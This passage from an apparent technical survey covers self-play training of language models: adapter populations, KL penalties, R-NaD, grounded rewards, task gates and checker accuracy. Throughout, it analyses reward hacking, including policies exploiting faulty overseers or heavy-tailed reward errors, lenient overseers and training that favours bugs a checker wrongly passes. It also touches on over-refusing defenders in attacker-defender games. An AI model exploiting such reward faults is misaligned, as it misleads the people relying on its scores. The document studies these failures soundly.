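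Wallace and colleagues also ran the kind of test that PopuLoRA lacks, trying attackers from different points in training against defenders from earlier and later points. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, which is good evidence of progress rather than cycling. When they trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on a narrow set of attacks. Even a single defender is therefore more useful if it keeps learning.

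### How many opponents, and which ones?

If different opponents are useful, a designer must still decide how many to include and how to pair them. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both choices with a pool of separately trained language models. In each duel, two models answer the same instruction and the others score their answers. The models then train on the results. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and the others respond. Here, the leader is an algorithm that chooses instructions expected to produce informative duels.

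Each model has a reputation that rises or falls with its results. Hahn and colleagues compared four ways of using these reputations to choose opponents and measured accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Choice of opponent | Training rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large reputation gaps first, then small ones (default) | 8 | 86.5% |
| Small gaps first, then large ones | 2 | 87.8% |
| Always a small gap | 2 | 87.5% |
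| Always a large gap | 2 | 86.1% |

The default had four times as many rounds as the alternatives, so the comparison doesn't show which strategy is best. The default might have scored higher after two rounds and then declined, or the alternatives might have declined if they had continued. The best and worst strategies also differ by only 1.7 percentage points, and with 956 test problems, the 95% confidence interval around each score is about 2 points in either direction.

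The results for pool size are similar. Accuracy was 87.5% with four models, 88.0% with six and 86.5% with eight. Hahn and colleagues suggest that a very large pool dilutes the competition each model gets, but they don't state how many rounds each pool size received, and the differences are too small to establish the effect. All three scores beat the single-model baseline of 85.7%. However, Hahn and colleagues report elsewhere that the best model in the pool scored 86.3% before any training, and the default method improves on that by only 0.2 points.

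A more useful finding is that the models lost little diversity over eight rounds. Their vocabulary stayed about as varied as before, the length of their answers changed little, and the models still differed more from one another than each had changed during training. Pretrained models with different histories may therefore stay different for longer than adapters that start from the same base. But Hahn and colleagues didn't compare the pool with a single model training on its own answers, so they don't show that the pool prevented collapse. At least six of the eight models also come from just two families, Qwen and Llama, and may share mistakes that no judge in the pool would detect. PopuLoRA checks answers with Python, which would detect a wrong answer even if every adapter made the same mistake.

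### What a population costs

Adapters greatly reduce the memory needed to train a population. Training eight complete 7-billion-parameter models takes about 900 gigabytes, using the earlier estimate of 16 bytes per trainable parameter. PopuLoRA's adapters change only the attention layers and have about 20 million parameters each. Eight of them need less than 3 gigabytes, plus about 14 gigabytes for the frozen base model, not counting the memory used to process text.

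Sharing a base model also saves time, because one pass through it can serve all the adapters at once. Creus Castanyer and colleagues estimate that, on the same eight H100 graphics processors, 200 steps take 61 hours for the single-adapter baseline, 80 hours for eight adapters (1.31 times as long) and 110 hours for 16. The ratio depends on the baseline leaving some hardware capacity unused, so it would be higher for a team whose processors are already busy.

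Compute is harder to control in a pool of different models because they can't share a base. In Hahn and colleagues' method, every model in the pool either answers or judges in each duel, so a round of 64 duels with eight models takes 512 model calls before any training. In one experiment on mathematics problems, about 41% of duels ended in a draw, which leaves no preferred answer to train on when the method uses DPO.

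## How much does a KL penalty to a reference model help?

A KL penalty needs far fewer computing resources than a population because it requires only one extra copy of the model, called the reference model. This is usually a snapshot from before training. The penalty grows as the probabilities the current model gives its answers diverge from the reference model's. Designers use it to limit how far a model can exploit a faulty reward, and to stop two opposing roles from cycling through the same strategies in response to each other.

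### What the penalty allows

With the penalty, training maximizes

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

where both averages run over prompts x and the current model's answers y. The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Its unit, when using natural logarithms, is the nat. The coefficient β sets how much reward each nat costs.

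If the reward is fixed, this objective has an exact solution. Shifting probability from one answer to another stops paying off once R − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every answer, which gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β. In a shared-weight loop the reward itself changes during training, so the formula gives only the current target.

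Suppose the reference model gives a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, and a faulty overseer awards 0.6 to the right answer and 0.9 to the wrong one. The odds of the wrong answer are then (0.05/0.95) · exp(0.3/β).

| β | Probability of the wrong answer | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
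| 0.1 | 51% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.89 | 2.68 |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 0.90 | 3.00 |

The wrong answer takes over quite suddenly, between β = 0.3 and β = 0.05. Choosing β = 0.3 to prevent this also limits useful learning. Suppose that on a second prompt the reward is correct (1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one), but the reference model answers correctly only 1% of the time. No single β works well for both prompts. At β = 0.3, the best policy gets the second prompt right only 22% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gets the second prompt right 99.6% of the time, but the wrong answer to the first prompt wins more than half the time.

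### Why distance isn't the same as direction

The penalty depends on how far the model has moved from the reference, regardless of whether its answers have improved, and some collapsed states are very close to the reference. If the reference model already approves 80% of answers, an overseer that approves everything is only 0.22 nats away. A model that always gives a correct solution the reference finds once in a thousand attempts is 6.9 nats away. At β = 0.1, the penalty reduces reward by 0.02 per verdict for the overseer and by 0.69 per answer for the model that gives the rare solution. The penalty for refusing everything can also be small. If the reference model refuses 30% of the requests in the training data, a model that refuses all of them is 1.2 nats away.

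The KL penalty may not cover the overseer's verdicts. Trainers normally compute it on the text they train the model to produce, so in a loop that trains only on the policy's answers, the overseer can become more lenient without increasing the penalty. A separate penalty on the verdicts would restrain this drift, but it would also preserve any leniency the reference model already had.

The penalty's pull also weakens as a collapse becomes complete. If the model refuses with probability p and the reference model with probability r, the penalty pushes on the logit of p with strength

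β · p(1 − p) · [logit(p) − logit(r)]

With r = 0.3, this is 0.27β when the model refuses 90% of the time but only 0.008β when it refuses 99.9% of the time. At that point, nearly every group of samples contains only refusals, and GRPO gets no reward gradient from such groups. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) names both effects in its title, for training that penalizes errors. A penalty is therefore more useful for slowing a collapse than for reversing one.

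### Rare but enormous errors

If the reward occasionally contains huge errors, a model can exploit them while staying very close to the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, and shows that the outcome depends strongly on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

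For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by about 2, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.006 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million answers gains about the same reward with a divergence of only 0.00001 nats. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 2 would require a divergence of at least 2 nats.

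Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Almost all of this policy's answers are the same as the reference model's, so their true value hardly changes. However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed rewards. If the error is independent of an answer's true value, and that value has no upper limit, lowering the penalty weight β towards zero raises the average true value without limit. They say independence seems not to hold in practice. It is especially doubtful when one model is both policy and overseer, since the answers it gets wrong may be the same ones it overrates.

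To see which case is more realistic, they examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests are only indirect evidence about the reward's error, because they measured the tails of the whole reward.

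Many shared-weight loops avoid the heavy-tailed problem because their rewards are bounded. A pass rate, an agreement share or a fraction of checklist items can't exceed 1. But the two-answer example also used rewards between 0 and 1, so a bounded reward rules out only the extreme version of the failure.

### How a penalty can stop cycling

The penalty can also make the players in a game converge, even when the reward is accurate. In the earlier a · d game, two players with separate numbers moved 64% further from the equilibrium over 100 simultaneous steps. Suppose we now penalize each player's squared distance from a fixed anchor at zero, as a stand-in for the KL penalty. With a penalty strength of 0.2 and the same learning rate of 0.1, magnetic mirror descent brings them 77% closer to the equilibrium over the same number of steps.

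Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced this method. At each step, a player chooses the policy that maximizes

E[q_t] − α · KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

where q_t is the estimated payoff of each action, ρ is a fixed policy known as the magnet, and π_t is the player's current policy. The α term pulls the player towards the magnet, and the η term keeps each step small.

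Let L measure how sharply one player's incentives change when the other moves. If the step size η is at most α/L², where α is the penalty strength, the divergence from the solution shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step. The guaranteed convergence is therefore very slow when the penalty is weak. With L = 1 and the largest allowed η, halving the divergence takes up to 70 steps at α = 0.1 and up to about 6,900 at α = 0.01. Without a penalty, the squared-distance version of the method becomes ordinary gradient play, which can cycle or diverge.

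However, the penalty changes the game being solved, so the solution can differ from the original equilibrium. If the anchor in the a · d game is at a = d = 1 instead of zero, the players settle about 0.28 away from the true equilibrium. With a uniform magnet, the solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones keep some probability. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that such a policy remains somewhat exploitable no matter how long training continues.

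Regularized Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, corrects this by moving the anchor. In the a · d game, each time the players settle, their position becomes the new anchor, which cuts the remaining distance to about a fifth. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used R-NaD to train DeepNash, which plays a board game with hidden pieces. The method repeats three steps:

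1. Change the reward so that each player pays for moving away from the reference policy and its opponent receives the same amount. This keeps the game zero-sum.
2. Let both players learn until they settle. The learning rule makes actions more likely when they do better than the player's average. The penalized game has a single resting point, and a measure of the distance to it keeps falling, which guarantees convergence.
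3. Make that resting point the new reference policy and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. With a penalty strength of 0.2 and a reference that shows heads 99.9% of the time, the players settle at 90% and 26% heads. Applying the closed-form optimum to both players again gives about 47% and 39% in the next round, and 48% and 50% in the round after.

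*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) provides the theory behind R-NaD. In theory, R-NaD recovers the original equilibrium if that equilibrium is interior, meaning that it gives every action some probability. DeepNash only approximates the method, since it uses a neural network and moves the reference after a fixed number of learning steps. It also filters out very unlikely moves. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on an online platform and placed third among the platform's human players, which is strong evidence that the approach can work far beyond toy games.

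*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) adapts this idea to language models with an algorithm called Nash-MD. It uses a preference model that estimates which of two responses a person would prefer. The policy is trained to beat an opponent whose probabilities are a weighted geometric average of the policy's own and the reference model's. The paper proves that, after T steps, the KL divergence between the penalized game's equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the penalty strength. This bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps at τ = 0.1, and after about 800,000 at τ = 0.01.

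| Method | Reference policy | Where the latest policy converges | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | Fixed | Equilibrium of the penalized game | Two-player zero-sum game; small enough steps |
| R-NaD | Moves to each resting point | Nash equilibrium of the original game | Two-player zero-sum game; players settle before each move of the reference |
| Nash-MD | Fixed, and mixed into the opponent | Equilibrium of the penalized game | Exact preferences; a separately adjustable probability for every response |

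Unlike the guarantee for fictitious play, all three guarantees apply to the latest policy. But they don't carry over to a language model that plays both roles with shared weights, because changing one probability also changes many others and because most proposer–solver games aren't zero-sum.

Even if training converged, the equilibrium could still be useless. In the always-refuse game, the attacker sends only malicious prompts, so a KL penalty computed on those prompts doesn't discourage the defender from refusing benign ones.

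Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD, which trains a policy against a mixture of itself and the reference model, on text summaries judged by another language model. When the reference model had a weight of 0.125 in the mixture, the resulting policy beat ordinary self-play in 59% of comparisons. Weights of 0.25 and 0.375 gave win rates of 50% and 55%, so the benefit was uneven. A policy trained only against the reference model won 21%. All of these runs already had a KL penalty, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the opponent rather than the penalty's strength, β.

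### What happened in shared-weight loops

Kuba and colleagues put a KL penalty on both roles in Language Self-Play, their loop in which one model writes instructions and follows them. The proposer earns more when the solver's answers score badly, which it can easily cause by writing meaningless text. Kuba and colleagues describe the penalty as pivotal for preventing this, but in some experiments the game still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense", such as the solver's habit, described earlier, of answering in Python.

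They therefore added a second reward for quality. The frozen reference model scores each query and answer from 0 to 7, with one point for each criterion met, such as a clear instruction or a response that addresses the core of the instruction. The solver receives this score on top of its usual reward, and the proposer receives the average score across the solver's answers. A nonsensical query now gets a lower quality score even if it defeats the solver. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

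The table gives win rates against the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Because of ties, the original model would beat itself only about a third of the time.

| Starting model | Before self-play | KL penalty only | KL penalty and quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | About 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama already trained on an instruction dataset | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

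The quality reward made almost no difference in the first experiment. In the second, self-play raised the win rate by 2.2 points with the reward and slightly lowered it without the reward. Most of the gain came from conversational questions, and performance on another set of typical chatbot queries fell.

We can't tell from these results what prevented the nonsense, because Kuba and colleagues also changed the main reward model. The Python habit appeared with an older reward model, whose rising scores didn't lead to better AlpacaEval results under any method. The runs in the table used a newer one that proved much more reliable. They also didn't report the value of β or a run without the KL penalty, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

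Pu and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a weak penalty isn't enough. All their runs used a coefficient of 0.01, including the coding runs that collapsed without a task filter. The closed-form optimum suggests why the penalty didn't prevent the collapse. With 16 samples, the agreement reward is 1 if all the answers match and 1/16 for an answer that matches no other. At β = 0.01, this difference multiplies the odds of the more popular answer by exp(94), or about 10⁴¹, even before GRPO's normalization. A penalty this weak can slow the collapse, but the optimum is practically the same as it would be with no penalty. Pu and colleagues didn't try stronger penalties.

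AdvGame (Paulus et al.) used a coefficient ten times as large, β = 0.1, for both the attacker and the defender, partly to keep the attacks readable. The GRPO version was still unstable, so even β = 0.1 doesn't guarantee stability, at least with separate weights.

The closest thing to a direct test is *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which compares β = 0 with β = 0.005 for rewards based on how certain a model is of its answers. In a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with one such reward, the penalty kept responses longer and more varied throughout training, which the paper describes as a moderate slowing of the collapse. This fits the theory, but the experiment covers only one model role and two values of β, so it can't show how strong a penalty a proposer–solver loop would need.

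Some training remains stable without a KL penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed it when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose reward combined a check of its answers with a signal from the model itself, and found that the model didn't drift far. PopuLoRA also trained without one. A penalty therefore seems to matter less when something outside the model determines much of the reward.

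### Moving the reference

A fixed reference eventually limits learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term can come to dominate the loss during long training runs, shrinking the updates. Some researchers drop the penalty because they expect a model to move far from its starting point as it learns to reason. *Scaling Up RL* keeps it for stability and to maintain entropy, but periodically resets the reference to a more recent version of the policy. Each reset returns the penalty to zero, so the model can continue improving.

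But a reset also accepts every mistake the model has learned so far. If the model reaches its optimum before each reset, n rounds of training give

π_n(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(n · R(x, y)/β)

which is the same as training once with a penalty of β/n. In the two-answer example with β = 0.3, the wrong answer's probability is 13% after one round, 28% after two, 51% after three and 89% after five. Each round looks modest, but together they remove most of the protection.

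Resets help R-NaD because the rules of Stratego determine who wins, so moving closer to the unpenalized game is an improvement. In a loop with a faulty overseer, the same procedure moves the model closer to fully exploiting the fault. A designer could measure accuracy on an outside test before each reset and keep the old reference if accuracy has fallen. Tracking divergence from the original model would also help, since divergence from the latest reference returns to zero at each reset.

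### What the penalty costs

A frozen reference takes as much memory as any other snapshot of the same model. It has to process every sampled answer once to calculate its probabilities, but it doesn't generate any text. A training update usually takes about three times as much computation as processing the text once, so the reference adds roughly a third to the update's computation, excluding answer generation. If training changes only an adapter and the reference is the base model, switching the adapter off gives the reference's probabilities without a second copy in memory.

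## Is a verifiable reward enough?

A KL penalty limits how far a model can exploit a faulty reward, but it doesn't correct the fault. A grounded reward can, because it comes from something the model can't change, such as the result of running a program. In a proposer–solver loop, the checker that supplies this reward can also act as a data gate, which filters proposed tasks before they enter training. The two uses are easy to confuse because systems such as the Absolute Zero Reasoner use Python for both, first to check the proposed programs and later to check the solver's answers.

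Checking answers doesn't help much if the task has no single right answer. Suppose the proposer writes a program that puts three words in a Python set and turns the set into a list. Python can order the words differently each time it starts, so there are six possible outputs. If all six are equally likely, even a perfect solver matches the recorded output only a sixth of the time. If the proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, it would get 0.83 for this program, compared with 0.5 for a sound task that the solver gets right half the time.

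### Seven combinations of reward and gate

Pu and colleagues tested the two uses separately in the Python experiment described earlier. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, for up to 700 steps and varied three things:

- The solver's reward. The grounded version is 1 if an answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. The intrinsic version is the agreement reward described earlier, which is the share of the solver's 16 answers that match the one being scored.
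- The proposer's reward. This is always one minus the solver's success rate, but the grounded version measures success against Python's output, and the intrinsic version measures it against the output that the proposer itself claimed.
- The gate. When it is on, a task enters the pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any response that the software can parse gets in.

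They repeated the experiment on a parallel task that removes some of Python's complications. Its programs are short expressions made from two integer variables and 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer, and the language was not in the model's pretraining data.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Twin accuracy |
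|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | About 14% | About 53% |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 63% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

On the Python task, every run with the gate learned and every run without it collapsed. The same split appeared on tests of predicting a program's input and writing code. With the gate on, replacing the solver's grounded reward with agreement among its own answers lowered performance by only 4 percentage points.

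On the twin task, by contrast, a solver with a grounded reward stayed near its starting accuracy without the gate, while a solver with an agreement reward got worse. Pu and colleagues conclude that the twin's language partly substitutes for the gate, since it can't produce ambiguous outputs. However, the twin's test had only 150 questions, so each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points. That is precise enough to show the two collapses, but not to show that 60% with the gate is better than 58% without it.

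### Two routes to failure

The first route is agreement on wrong answers. An agreement reward favours the most common answer, even without a majority. If 4 of 16 answers are right and the other 12 are all different, the right answer earns 0.25 and each wrong one earns 0.06, so training strengthens the right answer. This is how a model that starts at 14% accuracy can learn from its own votes. But if six of the wrong answers match, they earn 0.375 each and training strengthens them more than the right one.

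Invalid tasks make this worse because they have no right answer that could replace the one the solver already favours. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had converged on a false consensus, bad tasks earned higher agreement rewards than clean ones, so the reward did not limit their influence on training.

The second route also affects grounded rewards, and it depends on ambiguous programs like the one with three words. Without the gate, these programs fill the training pool, and the solver's reward increasingly depends on luck. The proposer's reward encourages this because it is highest for impossible tasks.

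Pu and colleagues say that no reward variant they tested was enough without the gate, but none of their variants penalized invalid tasks the way PopuLoRA does. A penalty might make invalid tasks rarer, but any that remained would still enter the pool.

The gate isn't perfect either. If a program has six equally likely outputs, two runs will agree 1 time in 6, and the program will pass whenever they do. Requiring a third matching run would reduce this to 1 in 36.

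### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

Pu and colleagues found that a proposer whose reward depends on true outputs made one kind of collapse faster, although one would expect it to make the loop more stable. With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the run with a grounded proposer reached near-complete agreement on wrong answers in fewer steps than the run with an intrinsic proposer. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

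They attribute it to the kind of task each proposer writes. A grounded proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, and they argue that these are the programs on which a solver rewarded for agreement can converge fastest on a shared answer. But the gate admits only programs that run and give consistent outputs, so if clean tasks speed up collapse, the gate should too. Instead, the run with the same two rewards and the gate on reached 67%.

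The proposer's reward may be another explanation. A grounded proposer gets the most reward when the solver's answers are false, so training will push it toward tasks on which the solver's answers agree but are false, and the agreement reward will then reinforce the error. However, this should also happen with the gate on, so it doesn't fully explain the paradox either.

Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the difference in speed could be due to chance. On the twin task, the run with the grounded proposer also ended with higher accuracy (38%) than the run with the intrinsic one (18%). The safer conclusion is that grounding the proposer's reward doesn't make up for an ungrounded solver and a missing gate.

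### Can the gate be loosened later?

A strict gate eventually leaves the loop short of new tasks, so a designer might want to relax it once training looks stable. Pu and colleagues tried this. They trained a model with the strict gate for 150 steps, then continued from that checkpoint while admitting 5% of the tasks that failed the check. For the next 250 steps, up to step 400, the model did about as well as one trained with the strict gate throughout. But at step 450 its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict run, and at step 500 it was 48.1%, compared with 68.6%.

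If a gate admits 5% of invalid proposals, the share of invalid tasks in the pool can be much higher than 5%. Suppose only 10% of proposals are valid. Out of 1,000 proposals, the gate then admits all 100 valid tasks and 45 of the 900 invalid ones, so 31% of the new tasks are invalid.

But when the gate leaked at this rate from the first step, late-stage accuracy was 66.8%, almost the same as with a strict gate. A leak is unlikely to do more harm by starting later, so some of the sudden drop may be variation between runs. Neither run supports loosening the gate.

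### Does the gate prevent collapse or only delay it?

Pu and colleagues' main claim is that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable, whatever the reward. One way to test this is to remove the proposer and train on a fixed set of human-written problems, nearly all of which have one right answer. Such a set is already about as clean as a gate could make it. If valid tasks were enough, training on it with an agreement reward should remain stable.

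A model can still collapse when its reward is easy to check but measures agreement among its own answers instead of correctness. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. They treated the most common of the model's 32 answers to each problem as correct. Accuracy on other tests at first rose about as fast as it did in training with the true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. By the end, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Rahman and colleagues found a similar failure in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. In one case, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because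 all its other attempts also ended in 0.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, looked for an intrinsic reward that avoids this. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on DAPO with five such rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made the model's answers too brief, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text, because a model can lower the average by repeating tokens it is sure about.

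He and colleagues explain the decline by "sharpening", in which training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. Under an agreement reward, the probability of the model's favourite answer therefore approaches 1, as described earlier. Their proof assumes that the favourite never changes and that its probability rises at every step. They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. In 22 runs, the model only became more certain of its original answer, and in only three did its answer change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

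However, sharpening alone doesn't explain such a severe collapse. If the model converged on its most common answer to each problem, its accuracy would end up close to the accuracy of voting before training, which is usually higher than that of a single attempt. Accuracy can fall much lower only if the model replaces those answers with one that it can give to every problem. Training on many problems encourages this, because giving the same answer everywhere raises agreement on all of them, including new ones.

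In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, after which the reward no longer changes the weights. In their experiments, training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed collapse, as did taking labels from a fixed copy of the original model. Rewarding a proposer for difficulty instead shifts training towards harder problems.

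These results suggest several possible reasons why Pu and colleagues' gated runs did not collapse with an agreement reward. The runs might have collapsed if they had been longer. At eight solver tasks per step, their 700 steps covered 5,600 tasks. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, so their model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 before its accuracy peaked. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered Pu and colleagues' pool, so the solver was mostly practising old tasks, which may also have prevented collapse. Predicting the output of a short program may also be easier than competition mathematics.

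The evidence for the gate comes from one small model, apparently one run per configuration, and closely related tasks. Pu and colleagues also didn't run the eighth combination, with an intrinsic proposer, a grounded solver and the gate on. The gate clearly delays collapse, since the Python runs that combined an agreement reward with no gate failed within about 200 steps, but it isn't clear that it prevents collapse indefinitely. The loop with two intrinsic rewards also still needs outside help to learn, because the gate uses Python to run every program.

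Training without true answers can still help for a while. Shafayat and colleagues' model roughly doubled its accuracy before the decline. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* notes that gains from this kind of training can also come from spurious rewards or from test questions in the model's earlier training data, so a rising score isn't always evidence that the model learned from the votes.

### How accurate does a checker need to be?

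Even a grounded reward can be wrong. A set of software tests may miss a bug, and an answer checker may reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the effect of such errors with Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = share of right answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass

| Checker | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | J |
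|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Noisy but useful | 90% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Misleading | 60% | 70% | −0.1 |

The sign of J matters more than the overall error rate. For a single prompt under GRPO, let p be the probability of a wrong answer. Rad and colleagues show that it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is negative, they take over, and if J is zero, the reward gives training no direction. The earlier toy overseer approved 90% of good answers, and its rewards stopped helping once it also approved 90% of bad ones, which is the point where J reaches zero.

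In this model, a noisy checker with positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. Their equation gives exactly that ratio when half the answers are wrong, but the ratio rises as the model improves. With a checker that makes each kind of error 25% of the time (J = 0.5), reducing wrong answers from 50% to 5% takes about 2.8 times as long, and reducing them to 1% takes nearly five times as long. If computing power is limited, training can therefore end with a worse model.

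A test of the prediction added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise a model can tolerate in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, each time a prompt came up, there was a fixed probability that they would swap passes and failures for all of its answers. A swap reverses the update, so at a 20% rate J is 0.6 and the average update keeps 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 60%, of its usual strength.

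Without noise, the model scored 89.0% on held-out problems, measured as the average share of tests passed minus small deductions for bad formatting. The score stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% noise and was 2 points lower at 30%, where J is 0.4. It dropped substantially at 40%, even though J was still positive. The drop at 40% fits the idea that noise slows learning, because all the runs had limited training. The results are imprecise, with 90 held-out problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

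### Why systematic errors are worse

Plesner and colleagues drew fresh errors every time, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them. Real checkers often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a checker passes 90% of right answers, every wrong answer with one particular bug, and no other wrong answers. If 5% of wrong answers have this bug, J is 0.85, which is high. But an answer with the bug earns 1 on average, while a right answer earns 0.9, so training favours the bug. Once all the wrong answers have it, J is −0.1. The index therefore depends on the model's current answers as well as on the checker, and a measurement from before training can become badly out of date.

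To test more realistic errors, Plesner and colleagues had language models predict whether each test would pass, instead of running the code. The trained model's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0% when Python ran the tests. Each judge had only one run, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. It does suggest that replacing execution with a small model's judgment can substantially lower the trained model's score.

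*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the natural gaps in real test suites. In three model families, training didn't increase the share of wrong programs that passed the tests, as expected for a checker with positive J. But close to half of the mistaken reward from weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in a predictable set of tasks. Average accuracy can therefore look fine while training rewards bugs in a particular kind of program.

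He and colleagues argue that external rewards scale better because a compiler doesn't become a weaker checker as the model improves. That is true of running a program, but checking whether the program is correct usually depends on a limited set of tests, which Rad and colleagues expect to become less reliable on harder problems. A grounded reward may need better tests as the solver improves, even if the software that runs them doesn't need to change.

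The theory also has limits in a self-play loop. When Pu and colleagues' gate let through 40% of invalid tasks, accuracy on the Python task fell to 0.4%. They calculate J for this gate as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and conclude that self-play needs a J well above zero. But their J measures how well the gate separates valid tasks from invalid ones, while Rad and colleagues' J measures how well the reward separates right answers from wrong ones. The solver in this run also had an agreement reward, whose J can be negative even if the gate's is 0.6. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but it does show that a gate needs to be stricter than its J might suggest.

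The theory makes one of Pu and colleagues' results harder to explain. If ambiguous programs only made the grounded reward uninformative, J would be near zero and accuracy should have stayed around 14%, but it fell below 1%. Random updates may have damaged the model, or the reward may have favoured bad answers. For example, the solver might have found one stock answer that often matched the recorded output of broken programs.

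### Grounding outside programming puzzles

OPT-Zero, in which one model writes and solves optimization problems, shows how a checker can work in another field. Jiang and colleagues limit it to problems with linear objectives and constraints, some of which require whole-number answers. They multiply three scores to get the proposer's reward:

reward = validity × correctness × structure

Validity is 1 if optimization software can read the problem and find a best solution, and 0 otherwise. This rules out problems with contradictory constraints and problems where a quantity such as profit could grow without limit. Correctness is 1 if the proposer's own code reproduces the best value, and a smaller constant if it doesn't. Structure is higher for problems whose variables and constraints interact in useful ways. Because the scores are multiplied, a proposer can't make up for an invalid problem by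 making it complicated. An invalid problem also has no best value to compare the solver's answer with.

Comparing values avoids some ambiguity. If a factory has several equally profitable production plans, the solver can choose any of them. The software accepts a value within 1% of the correct one. If the best profit is $1,000, any answer from $990 to $1,010 counts as correct.

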